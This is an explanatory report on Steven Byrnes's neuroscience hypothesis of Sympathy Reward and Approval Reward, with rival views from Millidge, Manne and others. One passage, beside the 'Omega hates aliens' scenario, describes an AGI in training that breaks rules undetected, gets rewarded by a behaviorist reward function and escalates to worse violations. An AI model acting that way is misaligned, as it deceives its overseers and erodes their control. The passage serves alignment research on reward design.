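# Steven Byrnes on Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward: two proposed innate social drives

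## The proposed brain circuit and its four kinds of reward

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes hypothesizes that the human brain produces two signals in response to other people, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's happiness feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad. Approval Reward makes the friend's approval feel good and their disapproval feel bad. Byrnes attributes both to one small innate circuit, which nobody has yet located, and thinks the two signals underlie much of compassion, morality, status-seeking and obedience to norms. He based the hypothesis on published neuroscience, the theory of learning algorithms and everyday observation.

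Byrnes took up neuroscience in 2019 because of a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects. Someone may one day build what he calls brain-like AGI, which would learn and plan by methods like the brain's. Its makers would want it to care about people, and knowing how people come to care about each other would help them. For this reason, he urged researchers to reverse-engineer human social drives in his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (November 2024), he sketched a circuit that might produce some of these drives. He then connected the sketch with ordinary life in two posts. *Social drives 1* (10 November 2025) divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward and examines Sympathy Reward, and its sequel (12 November) examines Approval Reward.

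### Reward, drive and desire

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, which can be a program or an animal, through the consequences of what it does. The agent acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and a learning algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat what came before a high number and less likely to repeat what came before a low one. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns how the world works, so it can imagine a plan and estimate the reward before trying it.

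Byrnes thinks that the brain runs some version of model-based reinforcement learning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes two learning processes that operate side by side throughout life. One updates beliefs. For example, a person can learn that Kampala is the capital of Uganda without wanting anything new. The other updates desires. Someone who enjoys an activity will want to do it again, and someone who becomes depressed may find old pleasures unpleasant and stop wanting them.

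Byrnes uses several terms more narrowly than everyday speech does. A reward is a positive or negative signal inside the brain, so cheese is not a reward, although eating it triggers rewards in a hungry mouse. An innate drive is a genetically specified circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that produces reward, and he supposes that humans have dozens of them. A desire is a learned concept, such as a nap or world peace, that has come to seem good because it was active just before a reward. Desires last only as long as they keep predicting reward. Much of the theory depends on this point, because it makes lasting concern for other people hard to explain.

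Hunger and pain fit the scheme easily because the body has sensors for both, but social rewards are harder to fit. If Jun mentions that Xiu finds you attractive, the news is thrilling, yet no gene could specify a sensor for it. The cortex learns its concepts from scratch as unlabeled patterns of activity, so a brainstem circuit has no obvious way to tell the pattern for "Xiu likes me" from the pattern for "Fang likes me". Philosophers and computer scientists call this the symbol grounding problem, and Byrnes designed his circuit to get around it.

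### From a face to a reward

The process starts with crude detectors for conspecifics, meaning other members of the same species. Byrnes infers that nearly all animals have innate detectors of this kind, because they treat their own species in special ways, by mating, fighting or huddling. In humans, the detectors would respond to faces, voices, gait and certain kinds of touch. When one fires, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag.

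A second component, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, allows the flag to come on when nobody is there. It learns to predict an innate reaction from whatever concepts are active in the cortex, using the actual reaction to correct its predictions. Once trained, its output can trigger the reaction on its own, so someone who has spent time with a colleague named Zoe will get the flag just by thinking of her.

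In Byrnes's account, the flag suppresses a person's attention to signals from their own body for a fraction of a second, which lets the brain model Zoe's feelings instead. The part of the cortex that models bodily feeling settles into whatever state best fits what the rest of the cortex is modelling at that moment, which is Zoe. If she looks stressed, the concept of stress becomes active. Another short-term predictor, which has learned from the person's own past stress what that concept means in the body, then gives its usual output. Because the flag is on, the brainstem treats this output as information about Zoe. The predictor stops learning during this lapse of attention, because otherwise it would register an error every time Zoe was stressed and the person was calm.

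Byrnes calls the result a transient empathetic simulation, though he warns that even this name may overstate what is only a learned association between how someone looks and the idea of a feeling. The simulation is distinct from the effect Zoe has on the observer. If she is a tyrannical boss, a separate predictor, trained on what the observer sees, will learn that her approach means trouble, whatever her mood. The simulation can convey only feelings. The observer can imagine Zoe looking at a saxophone, but the brainstem has no signal for saxophones, as it does for pleasure, pain and arousal.

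The reward produced by Zoe's apparent feelings depends on what Byrnes calls the friend-or-enemy parameter. When it is positive, her apparent pleasure produces positive reward and her displeasure negative reward, which is compassion. When it is negative, the signs reverse, and the result is spite. Byrnes therefore calls the whole arrangement the compassion / spite circuit. He says he is "a bit hazy" about how the brain calculates the parameter. One likely influence is experience. If a person's presence coincides with good things, such as food when one is hungry, the parameter for that person shifts towards "friend".

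The last component is bodily arousal, the brief jolt that comes with noticing something important. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, but dealings with the boss feel weightier, and the boss's moods matter more. Byrnes has arousal scale the reward up or down. He gives no equation for all this. A toy formula, which simplifies his account and is not his own, would be:

reward = sign × arousal × perceived feeling

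In this example, the sign is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, arousal runs from 0 to 1, and the other person's feeling runs from −1 for misery to +1 for delight. Three people look moderately unhappy, at −0.5. The neighbour, who evokes arousal of 0.2, yields +1 × 0.2 × −0.5 = −0.1, a slight discomfort. The boss, at 0.8, yields −0.4. A hated rival, also at 0.8, yields −1 × 0.8 × −0.5 = +0.4, a pleasure. The formula omits at least one effect Byrnes expects, namely that very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed.

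Using a single parameter also makes the shift from friend to enemy look smoother than Byrnes thinks it is. Replying to a commenter, he compared the parameter to hunger, which involves two groups of hypothalamic cells that inhibit each other. Activity can shift gradually from one group to the other, but each group also has its own effects. For example, the hunger cells increase pain tolerance, and the fullness cells increase sex drive. He suspects that "friend" and "enemy" are likewise two groups of cells, so that behaviour changes in kind when the parameter changes sign. Strongly negative values would prompt physical attack, which reduced friendliness alone would never do.

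Mixed feelings are an obvious difficulty, and a reader of *Social drives 1* asked how one can admire an enemy or pity a wounded opponent. Byrnes replied that the friend-or-enemy parameter follows attention and can flip within a second or two. For example, someone who deplores Genghis Khan's killings and then concedes his talent as a leader regards him first as an enemy and then as a friend, all within one sentence. This may be right, but the explanation is very flexible, since almost any ambivalence could be described as rapid alternation.

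### Four kinds of reward

Byrnes argues that the same circuit also makes you care how Zoe feels about you, because of when it fires. Some of its strongest triggers are eye contact, a face turning your way, and a voice saying "hey", and at those moments the other person is almost certainly thinking about you. If Zoe looks pleased just then, the concept active before the reward is "Zoe is pleased with me", so that becomes desirable. When the circuit fires while she is occupied with something else, the desire that forms is for her to be well.

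Crossing this distinction with the friend-or-enemy parameter gives four cases.

| | The other person is not thinking about oneself | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: a wish to see them happy and not suffering | Approval Reward: a wish for their liking, admiration and credit, and a dread of their blame |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: a wish to see them suffering and not happy | Provocation Reward: a wish to pick fights with them |

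The four names refer to groups of situations in which the same circuit fires. The rewards in the top row are strongest for people who register as both friendly and important, whom Byrnes calls "friends and idols."

Byrnes's impression is that compassion and the wish for approval vary separately between people, even though he proposes that a single circuit drives both. He suggests this is because people differ in what triggers the circuit. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to a figure at the edge of her vision or a voice across the street, but does react to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she grows up caring more about admiration than about other people's welfare. If this explanation is right, people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should lean towards status and away from compassion. Byrnes calls this a weak prediction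 and has not checked it.

### How a thought can bring reward

A person who realises that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment feels pleasure at that moment, though no new event has caused it. Byrnes explains such cases with a simpler example. A big spider nearby is dangerous whether or not it is in view. Genes can build a rough visual detector for a visible spider, but not for a hidden one, because there is nothing to detect and the two situations are alike only in meaning.

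Byrnes proposes that the brain exploits that resemblance upstream of reward, through learning inside the reward system itself. A short-term predictor has linked the concept of a spider to the innate alarm, so the thought of a spider sets off the alarm and produces a real negative reward. The aversion persists because the negative reward it predicts keeps arriving. Byrnes places the generalization upstream because it would not last if it happened only downstream of reward, in the desires and aversions that reward trains. An unseen spider would be frightening at first, but no negative reward would arrive while it was out of sight. The learning algorithm would gradually come to distinguish unseen spiders from seen ones, and people would learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes.

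On this account, compassion for absent people works the same way. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* illustrates this with a scenario called "Omega hates aliens", in which an all-powerful being named Omega offers Byrnes a button. On the first day, pressing it would put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien so remote that it can never affect him, and would save 100,000 people from contracting HIV. He presses it. The bargains get worse daily, until on the tenth day the button would vaporise a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and earn his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out if he pressed it.

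He compares this with an AGI in training that breaks a small rule without getting caught. The AGI gets its usual reward, so the learning algorithm reinforces the habit, and over time the AGI moves on to worse violations. Byrnes calls its reward function "behaviorist" because it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. An undetected theft can therefore receive the same reward as honest work. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he writes that nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist, and that curiosity rewards are among the few exceptions.

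His own reward function, by contrast, responds to his thoughts. When he thinks about the dying aliens, he feels a displeasure that he describes as just as real and immediate as stubbing a toe. The feeling does not fade with repetition, because the predictor behind the flag learns only when the innate detectors register an actual person. The predictor still operates when nobody is present, and it can respond to the idea of a suffering alien that has no face and speaks in gurgles.

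A commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep pressing the button, and attributed good behaviour more to the police and to people's dependence on each other. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness to show that this kind of reward function can exist, and makes no claim about how common kindness is.

### Whether empathy needs a special mechanism

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of this machinery is unnecessary. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) starts from a problem that any brain of the mammalian type must solve. Its model of the world has an enormous number of possible states, and it will experience reward in only a few of them. To plan at all, it needs a learned reward model that estimates the value of the other states by their similarity to states it has been in. An efficient world model will also use largely the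 same internal code for "pain" whoever is in pain, because separate concepts for self and others would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience to learn. The brain therefore represents another's pain much like its own, and the reward model assigns it some of the same negative value. In his account, concern for others begins with this generalization error in a purely selfish learner.

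This simple idea explains a good deal. If it is right, empathy should come in degrees and increase with similarity, and Millidge reports that people do empathise more with their own group and with species more closely related to ours. Empathy should also be widespread among mammals. Rats that watch another rat receive shocks become more sensitive to pain themselves, and rats will forgo food if the lever that delivers it also shocks a neighbour. Millidge allows that evolution could amplify this basic response, through hormones such as oxytocin, or suppress it. He cites a brain-recording study in which Israeli-Jewish and Palestinian-Arab adolescents at first responded similarly to the suffering of both groups, but their response to the other side's suffering then declined.

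Byrnes objected in the comments that the error should correct itself. Suppose a brain finds eating chocolate rewarding and, by Millidge's mechanism, also predicts reward at the sight of somebody else eating it. When no chocolate arrives, the reward model adjusts, and after enough of these errors it stops predicting reward at that sight. *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) expands the point by comparing tofu and feta. They look alike and are both eaten with a fork, yet no adult likes feta because they like tofu. "Me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu" are at least as different as the two foods, since only one of them fills my stomach, and a brain that can tell them apart well enough to predict the consequences can also value them differently. Byrnes allows that a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly be pleased to see someone else get one, but he doubts that this would last.

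Millidge answered that the correction often does happen, since people lose empathy with age and become numb to what they see repeatedly. He suggested that where empathy survives, the brain may pass the failed prediction to some other region, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and issues a reward or a punishment accordingly. Byrnes asked how that region would do this, and the circuit he sketched in 2024 is his attempt to answer that question.

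One commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* defended the spillover differently, arguing that in a very social environment the prediction is not an error, because being good to people usually does lead to being treated well. Byrnes replied that this sort of kindness would stop as soon as it no longer benefited the person being kind. He partly concedes another possible objection, that people flinch when they see a stranger punched in the stomach. A needless flinch does almost no harm and a missed one can mean injury, so the brain has little need to unlearn it. But he thinks judgements of good and bad involve vastly more neurons and much finer distinctions than the flinch does.

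Byrnes's argument about motives is stronger than Millidge's provided that learning never pauses, but in Byrnes's own circuit it does. A predictor trained on a person's own feelings also responds to somebody else's, as Millidge supposes, and this response persists because the flag stops learning from correcting it. Both accounts therefore start from the same response, but they differ over whether evolution had to add a mechanism to preserve it. The persistence of strong, self-sacrificing compassion in adults favours Byrnes, though it does not show that his proposed mechanism is the right one.

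### The state of the evidence

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes regards the innate detectors and the short-term predictors as "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about the lapse of attention. He considers his specific examples of social instincts, including the compassion / spite circuit, speculative and "oversimplified at best". A plausible location for the arousal multiplier is the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons whose activity can rise and fall within half a second. He has only guesses about where the other key parts are. He would look for the flag first in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, because cells there often take part in social behaviour, and he places the friend-or-enemy cells "probably" somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. As far as he knows, no one has identified either.

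Animal experiments provide only limited evidence for the circuit. Rats free a trapped companion only if they feel friendly towards it, as the circuit predicts. But Byrnes notes that a simpler mechanism would also explain this, such as an innate liking for the squeak of a contented rat. The spite half of the circuit predicts that rats will go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, but he found no clear evidence either way.

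The theory is appealing partly because one circuit covers compassion, avoidance of blame and respect for norms. Byrnes calls this elegant but says there could as easily have been "two or three or seven different circuits". If there are several, the four kinds of reward might still describe human motives well, but the claim that approval-seeking comes from the same circuit as compassion would be false.

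Behavioural tests are unlikely to settle the matter soon. The reader who raised the problem of admired enemies proposed recording facial muscles while prompts alternate between a person's merits and faults, to see whether warmth and hostility ever occur together. Byrnes doubted that this or almost any psychological experiment would be worth the trouble at this stage, because he could explain either outcome. If people with stage fright looked more at the audience's eyes, he could say that eyes cause the fright, and if they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding them. He openly acknowledges the danger of inventing explanations after the fact, but this also weakens his own case, because a theory this flexible gains little support from fitting everyday experience. He has more confidence in anatomical research, which could locate the brainstem's face detector, trace its outgoing connections,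 and study each target in turn as a candidate for the flag.

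## Sympathy Reward: compassion, indifference and dehumanization

Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant to think about, which motivates people both to relieve the suffering and to ignore it. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes therefore warns against taking the name too literally.

Helping feels like having a burden lifted. People often end up feeling better than they did before they knew of the problem, and Byrnes attributes this extra good feeling to Approval Reward. He also traces general moral principles partly to Sympathy Reward. For example, he thinks it is a large part of why the principle that we should prevent the suffering of all sentient beings appeals to people.

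### Five ways sympathy fails

Byrnes lists five ways in which another person's suffering can fail to have its usual effect. Suppose a commuter passes a man begging in the rain. The man registers as a friend (+1), evokes arousal of 0.5 and looks wretched (−0.8), so the toy formula gives +1 × 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4. The table shows how each failure would change that figure.

| Failure | What the commuter does | Reward |
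|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Looks at a phone and never thinks about the man | None |
| Not seeing a person | Notices him only as an obstacle on the pavement | None |
| Seeing an enemy | Takes him for a cheat, so the sign becomes −1 | +0.4 |
| Seeing someone unimportant | Barely reacts to him, so arousal falls to 0.1 | −0.08 |
| Misjudging how he is doing | Decides he doesn't mind the rain, so perceived feeling rises to −0.1 | −0.05 |

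Failing to see someone as a person is a gut reaction, and the commuter would still agree that the man is human. Byrnes's own examples are attending to someone's deformities instead of their face, and sensing them as an automaton without felt desires. We often misjudge other people's feelings because we assume they feel as we would. Someone who hates losing games will learn to link losing with sadness, and will assume Drew is sad when Drew loses. Experience can correct the assumption, but only if the person notices that it was wrong.

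### Why people look away

Every outcome in the table is less unpleasant than −0.4, so a brain that learns from reward has an incentive to bring one about. The simplest way is to look away and think about something else. Byrnes believes that people also talk themselves into the other failures, by finding reasons to see the sufferer as an enemy, scarcely a person, unimportant or actually fine. Taken at face value, the toy formula even makes hostility more rewarding than easing the man's misery to neutral, which would only raise the reward to zero. Byrnes does not draw that conclusion, and the formula leaves out any downsides of hostility.

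A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* asked why the brain doesn't go further and unlearn whatever thoughts lead to "she feels pain". Byrnes agreed that something like this happens. People sometimes burn out and leave jobs with traumatized clients, or stop seeing a friend who is always miserable. But he thinks the brain has limited control over its beliefs, because it learns its model of the world by predicting what will happen, whether or not the result is pleasant. A person who knows that Sally is unhappy cannot simply decide to think otherwise. They can only influence the belief indirectly, through motivated reasoning, which sometimes fails.

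Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. He suggests that people enjoy imagining how compassionate they look to others, and that anxiety draws their attention back to things they would rather forget. Love may also play a part, as may a separate innate drive to think about other people and spend time with them. All of these lie outside Sympathy Reward. The theory explains why helping and looking away are both tempting, but predicting which one a person will do would require knowing the strength of several other drives, which nobody has measured.

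Replying to a reader of the sequel, *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes proposed that the more overwhelming somebody finds another person's distress, the more attractive it becomes to shut that person out. Very strong sympathy could therefore look much like none at all. He compared distress at another's pain to litter in a park, where a visitor may pick up a single piece but will walk away from a dumpster's worth.

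The reader thought this might fit their own history of intense emotion in childhood followed by near indifference. Byrnes found the story plausible but wondered why it seems so rare if it can happen. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but researchers could test the idea by following unusually sensitive children into adulthood.

### Dehumanization and cruelty

Philosophers disagree about whether cruelty depends on seeing its victims as less than human. Byrnes does not enter this debate and the philosophers below do not discuss him, so the comparison with his theory is this report's.

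Kate Manne (2016), in *Humanism*, criticizes the view that people who recognize others as fellow human beings will be strongly disposed to treat them humanely, so that atrocities usually require a failure of recognition. Defenders of this view cite George Orwell, who declined to shoot a Fascist soldier in the Spanish Civil War because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran and had become a "fellow-creature". Manne replies that recognizing someone as human can also provoke hostility, since only a human being can be a rival, a usurper or a traitor. Elliot Rodger, who committed the Isla Vista killings in 2014, wanted to punish women for preferring other men, a grievance that assumed they had minds and made choices.

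Manne's hardest case is the Red Army's conduct in Germany. More than a million soldiers received a pamphlet that opened with the claim that the Germans were not human beings. Soviet soldiers went on to rape at least two million German women, in a spirit of vengeance and triumph that would make little sense if the soldiers had seen them as mere animals. Manne accepts that dehumanization sometimes explains cruelty, but thinks philosophers use this explanation far too often.

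In *Humanism*, a reply to Manne, Aleksy Tarasenko-Struc argues that people can see someone as human and as less than human at once. For example, a surgeon may see a patient as a collection of organs while still believing that he is a person. Rodger resented women as people, but he also wrote that they "think like beasts". A participant in the Rwandan genocide recalled that when he and others found a Tutsi in the swamps, they no longer saw a human being. Tarasenko-Struc defends only a modest form of the view Manne attacks. In this form, recognizing a person's humanity creates some disposition to treat them humanely, but stronger motives may override it.

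Byrnes's theory allows for both kinds of case, because it includes a "not a person" route and an "enemy" route, which should lead to different behaviour. If the victim does not register as a person, their feelings produce neither positive nor negative reward, and the result is indifference. If the victim registers as an enemy, the perpetrator finds their pain pleasant. The circuit has to detect the pain before it can reverse its value, so delight in cruelty requires a victim who registers as a person, much as Manne argues.

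Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. Tarasenko-Struc cites five experiments by Tage Rai and colleagues (2017), which suggested that dehumanizing people makes others more willing to harm them for practical ends but not for moral reasons. On Byrnes's theory, a loss of sympathy would remove an obstacle to using someone, but would not strengthen a desire to make an offender suffer. The match is loose, however, because the philosophers use "seeing someone as human" to mean crediting them with capacities such as reason and autonomy, whereas Byrnes means a reflex that a face or voice can trigger in a fraction of a second.

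Manne, Tarasenko-Struc and Byrnes agree most closely on why people look away from suffering. Manne discusses a story told by the philosopher Raimond Gaita about a woman, M, who had recently lost a child. While watching a documentary about the Vietnam War, M leaned forward to hear a grieving Vietnamese mother, then leaned back and said, "They can simply have more." Gaita believes that M could not conceive of the Vietnamese as having deep inner lives. Manne suggests that M may have understood the mother's grief all too well and pushed the thought away to avoid guilt or overwhelming compassion. Tarasenko-Struc also allows that people may want to suppress their sense of a victim's mind because they recognize it as human. Both philosophers come very close to Byrnes's idea of motivated indifference, without using any theory of the brain. On this view, M's remark would be an example of misjudging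 how someone is doing.

### Misplaced and excessive sympathy

Sympathy can also respond to things that do not warrant it. Byrnes gives the silly example of a campaign for teddy bear welfare and the serious one of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Byrnes adds that insect welfare campaigners are wasting their time if insects feel nothing, but he takes no position on whether insects can feel. Calling any of these cases a mistake requires first judging whose suffering matters, and he does not claim that his theory can provide that judgement.

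In principle, people should be as eager to imagine happy minds as they are to overlook unhappy ones, since they could share in the happiness, but Byrnes struggles to find examples. He notes that few people want films whose characters are contented throughout. He thinks anxiety is more likely to make people see feelings where there are none. Someone who can't stop worrying that insects are suffering on a huge scale may construct a story that justifies the worry, whether or not the story is true.

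Sympathy can do harm even when its object is a real person in real pain. For instance, a parent who cannot bear a child's tears might put off a vaccination and leave the child worse off later. Byrnes thinks this kind of trade-off is the main thing the psychologist Paul Bloom gets right in *Against Empathy* (2016). He agrees with most of Bloom's practical advice, including that people should be more impartial and weigh costs and benefits more often. But he disagrees with Bloom's claim that the "rational compassion" Bloom recommends has nothing to do with the empathy Bloom criticizes. Somebody who calculates how to save the most lives must already care about lives, and Byrnes thinks this concern comes largely from Sympathy Reward. Both could be partly right, because a feeling can make a person care about others and still be a poor guide to helping them.

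Sympathy Reward also pulls people towards hedonic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure and minimize suffering. The signal depends on how people seem to feel, not on what they want. It therefore gives us some motive to put unhappy people into an experience machine (an imaginary device that supplies pleasant illusions) even if they refuse, to rescue people from struggles they find meaningful, or to slip antidepressants into their drinks. Byrnes says that Approval Reward discourages such acts and usually outweighs this motive. His historical example, lobotomy, suggests a limit to this protection, since respected people approved of the operation enough to give its inventor a Nobel Prize.

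### The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics

The blogger Jai coined the phrase "the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics", a joking reference to quantum physics, for a common pattern in which people who get involved with a problem are condemned unless they solve it completely, even if they have improved matters, while critics who did nothing escape blame. Suppose Alice pays Bob, who is sleeping rough, a fair wage for an afternoon's work and then goes home. Bob is better off, yet Alice may attract more anger than the people who never went near him.

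Byrnes explains this as an indirect result of Sympathy Reward, which some people feel more strongly than others. Someone who feels strong sympathy for me will want to help when I am in trouble, while someone who feels none may ignore me or take advantage of me. From childhood, everyone learns to treat the first person as a friend and the second as an enemy.

They also learn where to look for evidence. If Alice is abroad, or has never heard of Bob, her failure to help him isn't evidence about her character. But if she is standing in front of him, onlookers can see whether his suffering overwhelms her. If she deals with him in a relaxed, businesslike way and then leaves, she will seem to lack sympathy, and people who care about Bob will start to see her as an enemy.

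This explanation accounts for an exception that Jai's summary does not cover. If Alice does everything she can, fails, and sobs on live television that she could not do more, people will praise her, although Bob's problem remains. If people simply blamed everyone who touches a problem, they would blame her too. But the explanation assumes only that people differ in how much they care and that others judge this from their behaviour. Most theories of compassion could accept both assumptions, so the pattern is weak evidence for Byrnes's circuit. The critics are also harder to explain than someone who has never heard of Bob, because they know about him and may be able to help. Byrnes answers that people over-generalize habits of judgement formed in everyday encounters.

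### Hard cases and the problem of testing

The commenter on *Social drives 1* who asked about admired enemies also asked Byrnes why people can feel envy when a friend wins an award, even though they like the friend. Byrnes replied that he stopped considering envy a social instinct in about 2023. He now regards it as a form of craving, an anxious frustration about something that is vividly in mind, strongly desired and unavailable. On this view, a child who has no juice and sees Sally drinking some feels much the same as a child whose usual lunchtime juice is missing because of a shortage. The envy becomes social only later, when the child starts to see Sally as the cause of the bad feeling and therefore as an enemy.

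In discussing pity for a wounded enemy soldier, Byrnes added that people have some control over where their attention shifts and tend to settle on whichever view feels better overall. He doubted that a single explanation would fit everyone, because some people take pride in mercy and others in viciousness.

Byrnes also asked why compassion often fails to grow with the number of victims, when stage fright does seem to grow with the size of the audience. He attributed the difference to distance, since news of a faraway earthquake reaches the circuit only through several steps of learned association, while a performer can make eye contact with one audience member after another.

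The commenter found these answers sensible but complained that Byrnes seemed to be "adding more gears" to the model as he went, which made it hard to tell whether he was drawing on one consistent theory or improvising. The commenter therefore suggested some experiments. One would record the electrical activity of facial muscles using electromyography (EMG). Admiration should activate the cheek muscle or relax the brow muscle, condemnation should do the reverse, and the two muscles should seldom be active together. A second experiment would deny people something they wanted, either through another person's choice or through bad luck. Both should cause frustration, but hostility should appear mainly when another person made the choice.

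Byrnes acknowledged the risk of "post-hoc storytelling" but thought he was fairly good at deriving known facts from a theory in a principled way, though he conceded that everybody may think this of themselves. He also described much of his previous reply as early, low-confidence brainstorming. In the EMG test, a volunteer told to admire a rival might instead remember an embarrassing moment from school. Nobody knows how facial expressions correspond to the hidden parameters, either. A smile and a frown that seem simultaneous might be alternating very quickly or be parts of a third expression.

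His more general objection came from Bayes' theorem, which says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × P(result | theory) ÷ P(result | rival)

Suppose a mixed expression has a probability of 0.4 on Byrnes's theory, once we allow for rapid switching, and 0.5 on a rival theory that permits true mixed feelings. Seeing a mixed expression would then multiply the odds of Byrnes's theory against its rival by only 0.8. Byrnes said that he rarely has two plausible hypotheses to compare, because finding one that fits neuroscience, evolution and ordinary life is hard enough.

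This is a fair criticism of the EMG experiment, but it does not answer the complaint about extra gears. Byrnes could make the theory more testable by committing to predictions, but he has been reluctant to. He expects a performer's arousal to jump at moments of eye contact, yet said the opposite result would mildly surprise him and probably not change his mind about anything important. A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposed that people who saw no human face for months should lose their empathy. Byrnes denied that the theory firmly predicts this, since the brain's learned concepts might drift much more slowly. He does abandon ideas. In June 2026 he told readers of an earlier post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, that very little of it was still worth reading, but he credited progress in his own thinking and did not mention any experiment that had proved him wrong.

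The theory is easier to test in the brain than in behaviour. Researchers could look for the proposed "friend" and "enemy" cells and switch them on in animals. Activating the "enemy" cells should make a companion's distress attractive, at least in a species that has the spiteful half of the circuit. Byrnes also hopes for a connectome, a complete map of the brain's wiring, and thinks one for the mouse is possible within years. But he can imagine dozens of ways to divide the same calculation among groups of neurons, and says he cares less about which is correct. If researchers failed to find one of the proposed groups, that would therefore count against a particular version of the circuit. Byrnes has not yet said which wiring would refute the theory as a whole.

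## Approval Reward: norms, status and self-image

Byrnes argues that Approval Reward makes people want credit, prestige, and to live by norms that other people respect. He also uses it to explain why people regard some of their desires as truly their own and others as mere urges.

### Credit, prestige and norms

People are especially likely to have feelings about us when we have just helped or harmed them, so Approval Reward makes credit pleasant and blame painful. This can produce what Byrnes calls "a desire to help", but it can also lead people to pretend not to know about problems, compete for credit, flatter their superiors and sugar-coat bad news.

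Someone may also be glad to see us when we have done nothing in particular for them. Wanting to be liked and admired in this general way leads people to seek prestige. Byrnes once attributed this desire to a dedicated "drive to feel liked / admired", but he now considers it one effect of Approval Reward. He still treats dominance, meaning status that rests on fear, as separate. In an earlier post, *Social status part 2/2*, he described an innate "drive to feel feared". The separation makes sense because Approval Reward would make it unpleasant to cause a friend displeasure, and fear is a form of displeasure. Byrnes says he has not thought much about how the drive for dominance works.

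Suppose someone brings Zoe good news. Byrnes thinks the messenger finds Zoe's happiness attractive in itself, and any gain in prestige is incidental. Some theorists instead treat prestige as the real aim of all approval-seeking. On their view, the messenger expects that Zoe will be happy and will therefore admire them a little more in future. The two theories differ over which thought is active when the reward arrives, and so over which thought comes to seem good. Byrnes calls this a minor dispute, since both theories predict roughly the same behaviour. Their predictions might differ if Zoe were about to emigrate, because her future admiration would then be worth little, but her delight would be just as pleasant.

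People's norms can be almost anything their friends and idols admire, including honesty, ruthlessness, tidiness and skill at skateboarding. A 13-year-old will copy 17-year-olds, who seem impressive, and ignore or deliberately flout the norms of 40-year-olds. Byrnes thinks that self-described rebels are nearly always following norms too, perhaps those of film characters or historical figures. He concedes that "norm-following" is an imperfect name, because someone who starts a fashion has no norm to follow but still hopes the right people will like it. Since people can come to value something merely because others do, a group may end up caring deeply about almost anything, so the theory predicts that people will adopt their idols' norms but not what those norms will be.

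Approval Reward depends on how other people seem to feel, which we can misjudge. Byrnes describes an 8-year-old who begs him to watch a video game victory, hears Byrnes say he doesn't care, and thanks him joyfully anyway. The boy assumes others feel as he would. Byrnes expects children to make this mistake less as they learn what interests other people.

He also tentatively explains why embarrassed people look away or cover their faces. An onlooker's disapproval hurts more when either person is more aroused, because the onlooker disapproves more strongly or the embarrassed person is more affected by it. Eye contact raises both people's arousal. In the toy formula, mild disapproval of −0.3 from a friend and arousal of 0.4 give +1 × 0.4 × −0.3 = −0.12. If eye contact doubles both figures, the result is −0.48, four times as bad. Byrnes allows that covering one's face might instead be a separate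 innate reaction or a cultural habit.

### How admired motives come to feel like one's own

Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If their friends and idols admire walkers and look down on readers, they will probably come to see walking as what they really want and reading as a bad habit. When they skip a walk, they will complain of being addicted to a silly book. If their friends and idols were bookish, they would instead blame their walks on restlessness. Byrnes calls the admired motive ego-syntonic, meaning the person endorses it as their own. Whether a motive is ego-syntonic also predicts whether they will use willpower to act on it, and whether they would want to change it through therapy or drugs.

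Byrnes's explanation starts from thoughts about oneself. Picturing oneself as a person with an injured knee is such a thought, especially if one pictures the injury from the outside, but just feeling pain in the knee is not. The idea of oneself is therefore closely linked to the idea of how one looks to others. This is why the thought of oneself doing something admirable brings some Approval Reward, and the thought of oneself doing something embarrassing brings the opposite. Byrnes also argues, in a separate series of posts, that a desire feels like one's own when it seems good as part of a thought about oneself. For example, if "me, out walking" seems good to someone and "me, in bed with a novel" does not, they identify with the desire to walk, even if they enjoy the novel more.

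The rule has exceptions because thoughts about oneself can also seem good or bad for non-social reasons. Without the claim about which desires feel like one's own, Approval Reward would explain why people want others to see them walking, but not why they disown the wish to read.

Evolutionary psychologists often attribute flattering self-images to an evolved instinct for self-deception. Byrnes cites Robert Trivers's *The Folly of Fools* (2011) and Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson's *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), but rejects such an instinct as neuroscientifically implausible. He thinks sociologists such as Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatrical performance, have a different explanation in mind, in which people want approval and so talk themselves into believing they have admirable traits. Byrnes used to agree, but now thinks the process is subtler than wishful thinking.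 His example of the reluctant reader supports this, because the reader admits to reading and disowns only the desire. But wishful thinking could still explain people's false beliefs about their virtues.

### Pride and the imagined audience

Impressing a friend takes time and may fail, but imagining the friend's approval immediately brings a faint version of the same reward, because a thought alone can trigger it. Byrnes says people sometimes call this feeling pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when wearing a pair or mocking a stranger in skinny jeans.

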